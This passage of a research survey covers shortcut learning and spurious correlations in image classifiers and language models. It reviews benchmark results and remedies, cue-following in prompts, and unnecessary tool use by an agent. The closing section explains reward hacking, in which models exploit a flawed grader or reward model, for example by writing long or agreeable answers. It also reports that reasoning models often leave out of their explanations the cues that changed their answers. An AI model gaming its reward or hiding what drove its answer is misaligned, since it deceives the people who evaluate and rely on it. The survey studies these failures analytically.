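On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. Across four datasets, it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on average, without group labels for the training examples.

The collected mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the collection. The published figures imply that about 27% were landbirds on water and about 53% were waterbirds on water, so the background matched the bird in more than half of the collected images. This is probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. When the researchers left the waterbirds on water out of the collection, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. *Just Train Twice* therefore seems to work partly by correcting class imbalance. Double effects like this make successful remedies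 hard to interpret.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, explain mathematically why a network's early outputs reveal the groups. In their model, each input is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. Early in the training of a wide two-layer network, the contribution of each feature to the output grows in proportion to

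core feature: ‖v_c‖² × n_c / n

spurious feature: ‖v_s‖² × (n_{c,s} − n_{c′,s}) / n

Here ‖v‖ is the size of a feature in the input, and n_c of the n training examples belong to class c. The spurious feature appears in n_{c,s} examples of class c and n_{c′,s} examples of the other class, c′.

Suppose the classes are equally large, the correlation is 95%, and the spurious feature is twice the size of the core feature. The core feature contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the spurious feature contributes 4 × (0.475 − 0.025) = 1.8. Apart from noise, the output is proportional to 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 for a majority example and 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3 for a minority example of the same class, so the two groups form separate clusters.

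Yang and colleagues call a feature simpler when it has less noise relative to its size, so their theory is more about how prominent a feature is than how many pieces its decision boundary has.

The SPARE method trains a network for one or two passes through the data, clusters its outputs within each class, and then draws examples from the small clusters more often. It raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.3% on CelebA. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the clusters also showed that the network was using green leaves to recognise insects, a shortcut that nobody had labelled.

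The success of both methods is good evidence of a link, because it shows that what a network learns first helps predict which groups it will do badly on. But neither method changes the network's bias toward easy features. The second stage trains the same kind of network on data in which the shortcut is less reliable, so group robustness can improve while simplicity bias stays the same.

### Searching for shortcuts inside a network

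Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for shortcuts in a trained network's representation without labels for backgrounds or other cues. They start with held-out examples that the network classifies confidently. For each class, they gather examples that the network assigns to that class, some correctly and some wrongly. If the network labels both a duck on a lake and a pigeon on a lake "waterbird", something the two pictures share may be responsible.

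The method then searches for a few directions in the representation that are enough to produce the same answer for both kinds of example. Finally, it retrains the last layer to minimise

(loss on the complete representations) / (loss on the shared directions alone)

This rewards the layer for classifying the examples correctly and for being unable to do so from the shared directions.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA, from 58.5% to 79.9% on CivilComments, and from 22.0% to 75.0% on chest X-rays grouped by diagnosis, race and gender. A method that targets shortcuts can therefore greatly improve group robustness. On the X-rays, however, even randomly chosen directions gave better results than none, so part of the benefit does not come from finding a real shortcut.

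Alavi reran the method alongside others, using the same optimiser for all of them. It reached 85.6% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on CelebA, close to the original results. On one version of Spawrious, a benchmark that links classes to locations, it scored 55.1%, the same as ordinary training.

### When another shortcut takes over

A remedy can also fail to transfer from one shortcut to another in the same dataset. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to test this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, correlate with the label. The classes are equally large, so class imbalance plays no part. Li and colleagues found that mitigating one shortcut made networks rely more on the other.

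Yang and colleagues' results on UrbanCars show such a trade-off within a single method. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with images where both cues fit the usual pattern.

| Method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Train Twice*, mistakes collected after one pass | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| *Just Train Twice*, mistakes collected after two passes | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
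| SPARE | −5.3 | −3.1 | −8.9 |

Collecting the mistakes one pass later made the network much more vulnerable to backgrounds and less vulnerable to objects. SPARE appears to have avoided this trade-off, but the result is uncertain. Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% for SPARE, but applying their stated method of calculation to the last table row gives 87.7%. In Alavi's runs, SPARE reached only 22.9% to 32.3%.

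Alavi found the same effect on bird photographs with two cues, a background and a watermark. Randomising the backgrounds in the training images lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose in both cases and reached 98.2% when Alavi randomised both cues.

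A further experiment used pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues. Randomising four of the cues in training did not protect the network from the others. On images where only the other cues were misleading, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on average. If shortcut learning were a single tendency that training could remove, randomising four cues should have given at least some protection against the others.

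Language models can switch cues in the same way. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks, each with a true rule and two misleading cues. The known cue was a particular word or number, and the hidden cue was an overlap between the two inputs. They then trained BERT with three popular methods for removing a known bias.

One of these methods, importance reweighting, weights each example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that a model using only the known cue assigns to the right answer. An example with p = 0.95 counts a tenth as much as one without the cue, for which p is 0.5. The table shows how often BERT's answers agreed with each cue, where 50% means no influence, and its accuracy on examples with neither cue.

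| Task | Known cue, before / after | Hidden cue, before / after | Accuracy without cues, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two lists | 98.6% / 50.1% | 53.4% / 59.0% | 94.5% / 94.0% |
| Compare the sums of the first five numbers | 97.8% / 49.9% | 60.6% / 90.4% | 83.0% / 80.1% |
| Check whether such a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 97.9% / 50.1% | 68.7% / 99.5% | 49.9% / 49.9% |
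| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 90.2% / 48.6% | 75.0% / 99.9% | 67.6% / 67.1% |
| Reason with "and" and "or" | 84.7% / 49.2% | 63.7% / 90.4% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 92.4% / 47.4% | 72.7% / 100% | 50.2% / 51.1% |

The method removed the known cue's influence almost completely, so it would have passed a test for that cue alone. But BERT usually came to rely more on the hidden cue and did no better at the task. Across all three methods and six tasks, the hidden cue's influence rose in 15 of 18 cases.

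The number tasks suggest that the hidden cue has more influence when the true rule is harder to learn. The cue had little effect when BERT compared two numbers, which it could do easily, but it almost completely determined BERT's answers on divisibility, a rule BERT never learned. A preference for easy features would produce this pattern. The results for "and" and "or" fit this explanation less well, because BERT had mastered the rule and still followed the hidden cue when it was present.

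### Methods for new domains

*Domain generalisation* methods typically train a network on data from several sources, or domains, so that it will work on a new one. Others might call the failure they address dataset bias. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results.

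Tiwari and Shenoy report results on NICO, a dataset of animals in which some contexts, such as particular surroundings, never appear in training. Ordinary training scored 75.9%, and invariant risk minimisation, a well-known domain-generalisation method, scored 59.2%. SiFer reached 86.2%, and Zheng and colleagues later reported 90.5% for ShortcutProbe. On this dataset, remedies for simplicity bias and shortcuts did better than several methods designed for new domains. However, the validation images used to tune SiFer included the new contexts, which helped it somewhat.

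In 2026, Delzer and Bender wrote that independent comparisons sometimes find ordinary training equal to or better than the latest methods. But this is not true of every kind of failure. In Alavi's 2026 comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 87.6% on CelebA, where researchers know the spurious correlation and have labelled the groups. A new domain can differ from the old ones in many ways at once, so a method that removes one known correlation may leave most of the differences in place.

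Delzer and Bender ran tests on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO or retraining the last layer. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds altered versions of images to the training data to break the correlation.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose the final model. *Just Train Twice* chooses settings, such as the number of training passes before it collects misclassified examples, by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Zheng and colleagues chose by worst-class accuracy and also got 40.6% with the method on CelebA, less than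 the 45.6% from ordinary training.

Comparisons commonly use worst-group accuracy on validation data to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method it tests this way, including methods that train without group labels. This selection can itself be a remedy, since Idrissi and colleagues' well-tuned ordinary training did almost as well on Waterbirds as *Just Train Twice*. A high score may therefore reflect the validation data more than the mechanism a method targets.

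The labelled set can be small, but shrinking it too far lowers accuracy. *Just Train Twice* reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. A random sample of the smaller size would contain about seven waterbirds on land, so one image would change the group's measured accuracy by about 14 points. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) recommends choosing by overall loss when validation data are scarce, because estimates for the worst group are too noisy. Delzer and Bender had the same problem when the spurious correlation was as strong in the validation data as in the training data, which left very few minority examples to guide the choice.

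*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a method whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 90.9% to 89.3% when the validation images had no group labels. But half of those images show a bird against the "wrong" background, so average accuracy on them is already lower for a network that relies on backgrounds. Average accuracy would be a much poorer guide if the validation images had the same correlation as the training images.

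## Do large pre-trained models still take shortcuts?

Most remedies for shortcuts are designed for a network that learns one task from one labelled dataset. A large language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions. Such broad training might remove shortcuts, because a cue that works in one source of text often fails in another, but it might also add some, because the model can learn any association that helps it predict words.

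Researchers began applying the four names to language models when the models were much smaller. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews models that mostly had fewer than a billion parameters. Researchers pretrained these models on general text and then *fine-tuned* them, training them further on a labelled dataset for one task. The review attributes shortcut learning to biased datasets and to a simplicity bias in standard training, and gives "worst-group loss minimization" as another name for giving hard examples more weight. Each task still had its own training set, so all four names applied much as they do to Waterbirds.

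Du and colleagues also reported that larger versions of these models did better on unfamiliar data. But *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) found that larger models were more likely to exploit cues inside a prompt, and that one appearance of a cue could be enough.

### Cues planted in a prompt

A few answered questions placed before the real one in a prompt can act as a small training set, because the model continues their pattern without any change to its weights. In one experiment in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), a black square marked the right option in every example, then a possibly wrong option in the final question. The experiment measured how often models that switched to the marked option mentioned the square.

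Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ordinary models, mentioned it 3% of the time. The *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, mentioned it 17% (Qwen), 25% (DeepSeek) and 35% (Gemini) of the time. Their explanations therefore revealed the cue more often, but most still left it out. Following the square is also not clearly a mistake, because it is a perfect guide in the examples, like location in the stars-and-moons images, and nothing in the prompt indicates that it will stop working.

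Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured how often cues change answers. They gave multiple-choice questions to models from six open families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and added one of four cues that pointed to a wrong option:

- a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
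- the same question, shown earlier with the wrong answer

When instruction-tuned models had answered a question correctly without a cue, adding the cue made them switch to the wrong option 4% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the cue. The researchers took the first letter each model would give as its answer, so the models could not reason first. The rates could be lower for models that reason before answering.

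Most of the pretrained models that Gupta and colleagues tested in plain text already followed cues, so these failures did not begin with instruction tuning. In four of the six model families, further training made the models follow cues less. But the last stage of training, in which reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that a program can check, made cues more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter model showed no change, but this stage had altered its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion version, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

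The four kinds of cue also seem to work through the same parts of a network. In three of five models, the researchers reset eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switches across all four kinds, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

Training can make a model rely less on a cue without teaching it when to trust that cue. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), the same researchers trained two small models to give the same answer with and without a user's suggestion. All four versions of the method reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct ones by about as much. The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. One version removed 82% of the harmful influence on Llama 3.1 8B when the suggestion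 came before the answer options, as in training, but only 17% when it came after them.

A user's suggestion is often good evidence, so a model that ignored all suggestions would not be following the intended rule either. Suggestions therefore differ from the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which the designers never want the model to use.

### Sentence patterns

Language models can also associate a sentence's phrasing with a topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for example, used the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They then had the models complete facts in familiar and unfamiliar patterns.

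| OLMo-2 model | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | Pattern from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Reversing the meaning hardly changed accuracy, but changing the pattern cut it by 41 to 54 percentage points, with the largest drop in the largest model. The words still mattered to some extent, because accuracy was at most 28% when random words filled the usual pattern. Each type of fact had only one pattern in the fine-tuning data, so the experiment shows that a broadly pretrained model can still learn a shortcut from skewed data. It does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

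Shaib and colleagues looked for the same problem in models they had not trained. On a task that asks whether a message is positive or negative, they sorted the patterns by whether each model answered correctly with the original wording, then replaced some words with synonyms. GPT-4o scored 69% on the patterns it had originally answered correctly and 36% on the others. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both sets. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because the sorting partly explains any lower score on the second set.

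*Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) found that standard models were, on average, less affected than reasoning models by short added phrases that merely look like reasoning. On preference questions, o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 0.79 without the phrases and 0.65 with them. The wrong option always came second, so it is unclear whether the phrases drew the models to the wrong answer or to whichever option came second.

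### Maths problems with changed details

Another test for shortcuts changes details that should not affect how a model solves a problem. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that Jessica is 24, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The model failed when the problem also mentioned the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), Mirzadeh and colleagues found that an irrelevant clause could lower accuracy by up to 65%, and concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

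Newer models lose much less accuracy. In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) made templates from 248 school maths problems and filled each one five times with new names or numbers, with or without an irrelevant sentence. The table shows accuracy on the English problems.

| Model | Original | New names, irrelevant sentence | New numbers | New numbers, irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
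| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 91.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 93.3% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 94.6% | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0% | 96.2% | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.1% | 87.3% | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.4% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 90.7% |

GPT-4.1 lost 16.8 points in the hardest version and GPT-5 lost 8.8. The new numbers alone accounted for 14.9 points of GPT-4.1's loss, and the irrelevant sentence added only 1.9. GPT-5's loss was split more evenly, with 4.0 points from the new numbers and 4.8 from the irrelevant sentence.

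A model that fails when a problem's numbers change may have memorised the published problems, which is overfitting rather than a shortcut, or the new arithmetic may be harder. Adding an irrelevant sentence is a better test for shortcuts. School problems rarely contain numbers that aren't needed, so a rule that uses every number usually works on them but fails when someone adds an irrelevant one.

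Xu and colleagues conclude that newer models are more robust, but in English Qwen 3.5 27B lost more accuracy than the older Qwen 3 32B. Size had no consistent effect either. Larger Gemma 3 models lost more than smaller ones, while the larger of OpenAI's two open models lost less. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the minimum, so models that reason at length might do better.

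*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from an American mathematics competition in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for the open reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Strong reasoning therefore does not guarantee robustness to changes in the text. The paper attributes the open models' losses to overfitting to standard formatting. But the altered text may also be harder to read, so a drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model took a shortcut.

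### Objects that a scene suggests

Vision-language models still make errors that resemble the background shortcut in Waterbirds. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) built a test from such errors, starting with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers then looked for errors that a misleading cue could explain. For example, a person holding an umbrella on a sunny day could mislead a model when the question is about the weather.

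For each of these questions, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more, and tested 15 models.

| Model | Original images with the cue | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
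| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The larger Llama model did better on ordinary questions but worse when a misleading cue was present. The two reasoning models did best on the generated images but were right only about half the time.

The gap between the columns exaggerates the problem, because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and images where a cue did harm. Reviewers attributed only 194 of the original errors (1.7%) to a misleading cue. The true share may be higher, because GPT-4o sorted the errors first and could have missed many cases.

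Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images with misleading cues raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues that were absent from those images. With Alavi's cats and dogs, by contrast, randomising four cues gave no protection against the rest. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. But the obvious answer was wrong in every image used for fine-tuning, so the model may partly have learned to avoid obvious answers. Its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, which fits this explanation.

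Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured reliance on a cue more directly in 40 open models. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually appear with it, and asked each model whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph. A model's *reliance* on the scene is its error rate on the first question minus its error rate on the second, so a model that answers "yes" to everything scores zero.

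For a single cue, they predict a model's error on a new set of questions as

error = error on ordinary questions + reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads

Suppose model A gets 10% of ordinary questions wrong and has a reliance of 0.4, while model B gets 14% wrong and has a reliance of 0.1. If the scene never misleads, A is better. If it misleads on half the questions, A's error is 30% and B's is 19%. Their errors are equal when it misleads on about 13% of questions, so no single ranking of the two models is right for every use.

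Reliance on the scene, measured with the edited photographs, predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited ones, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's tendency to answer "yes". On two new image collections where most questions were misleading, choosing a model by predicted error instead of ordinary error lowered the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. It did not help on COCO, a third collection. Models that relied heavily on the scene did not rely more on misleading text pasted into a picture; the correlation across 18 models was −0.34, with a margin of error that included zero.

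Newer models invent fewer objects. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found very few invented objects in descriptions by multimodal language models, compared with descriptions by older captioning systems. But in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro still reported a teddy bear in a bedroom that did not contain one.

### The names without a labelled training set

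Of the four terms, "shortcut" needs the least adjustment for large pre-trained models, because researchers can still alter a cue and see whether the answer changes. Dataset bias is much harder to establish. Shaib and colleagues could not confirm that GPT-4o was trained on the dataset from which they took their sentence patterns. Even when developers publish their data, labeling every possible cue in a web-scale collection is impractical, as Yang and colleagues point out.

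Researchers therefore study smaller datasets instead. Mohammad and Younis used the labels of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to find which objects usually appear together. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports strong links between objects and backgrounds in the same collection. A model's pretraining data may well contain similar links, but if the only evidence for them is the model's mistakes, using them to explain those mistakes is circular. The same problem affects the argument in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) that spurious associations in training text cause confident false statements, which persist as models grow. Mansour and Heckel found that the text a model generates reveals which dataset it was trained on. This provides some indirect evidence about a hidden corpus, but it does not identify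 which associations are misleading.

With group robustness, the difficulty is defining the groups. Sagawa and colleagues combined a label with an attribute, but an essay or a conversation has no single label. Researchers can still form groups around one decision within a longer task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a language-model agent that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and put a meaningless tag resembling a web-index reference before every factual question. The reward depended only on the final answer.

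They then tested the agent on school maths problems with and without the tag. It searched the web on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the others. Before training, the tag had made almost no difference to how often it searched. The trained agent's accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so worst-group accuracy would barely have revealed the shortcut. A different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

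The same study shows why simplicity depends on what a model has already learned. When the researchers marked the factual questions with tags that suggested computer code, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. These tags and the web-index tags are all short strings that identified the factual questions perfectly, so neither kind is obviously simpler or more predictive. The web-index tags probably had a larger effect because pretraining had already linked references to a web index with searching. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, that link was more available before the new training began.

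However, prior knowledge was not enough to create the shortcut. Code-like tags on the maths problems fitted Python in meaning but led to little needless use of it. The agent had hardly improved at those problems, while its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent associates a cue with a tool only after it learns to use the tool well. If so, a more capable agent could be more prone to this shortcut, but the comparison covers only two tools, and other differences between them may explain the result.

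Existing knowledge can also make a behaviour quick to learn. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, about 200 general examples without any cues were enough to make a pretrained Llama model follow cues in conversation as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to attention heads that had already formed during pretraining. Part of the change, however, arose because pretrained models seldom answered correctly in a conversational format, so cues had few right answers to change.

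### When the reward is at fault

A model can also learn an unintended rule because its training rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a program grades answers to maths problems and mistakenly accepts any long answer. A model trained on those grades may learn to write long answers instead of solving the problems, even if the problems are balanced so that no cue predicts the solution. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

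*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) includes this case in its definition of "shortcut reasoning", along with the use of hints in a prompt. Reasoning counts as a shortcut if its answer passes a biased grader but would fail an unbiased one. The definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* would exclude the long answers because it requires a spurious correlation, and nothing in the problems is correlated with the right solution.

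The broader definition is useful because it captures what the two cases share. In both, a model scores well by following an unintended rule, and researchers can expose the rule by removing the hint or correcting the flaw that rewards it. But the definition obscures a difference in how the failures show up. Even an accurate grader would hardly reveal the background rule in Waterbirds on images like those in training. The long answers are wrong on the training problems themselves, so an accurate grader would reveal the failure without any new kind of problem. The remedies differ for the same reason, since collecting more balanced problems would not fix a grader that accepts long answers.

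Some cases combine the two. Developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train a language model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that reward models often overfit to length and an agreeable tone. A reward model that does this has taken an ordinary shortcut, and a language model that writes longer answers to get higher scores is exploiting a flawed reward. Lu and colleagues trained a second network to recover a prompt's intent from the answer, and used its errors to steer the reward model away from features unrelated to the prompt. The reward model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

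A reward can also reinforce a shortcut even when it grades every answer correctly. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes models that are rewarded for right answers they reached by treating a correlation as a cause. It calls the result "Reward Entrenchment" and links it to work on shortcuts and simplicity bias. A model that treated moonlight as the cause of tides could still predict them well, and would go wrong only if asked how a floodlight would affect the sea. This is closer to the background rule than to the long answers, because the grading is correct and the error appears only under new conditions.

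The needless web searches are a similar case. A misleading correlation in the training data caused them, and a reward based on the final answer gave the agent little reason to stop. Yang and colleagues fixed this by changing the reward without changing the data. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. With this penalty, the web-index tag no longer increased searches on the maths problems.
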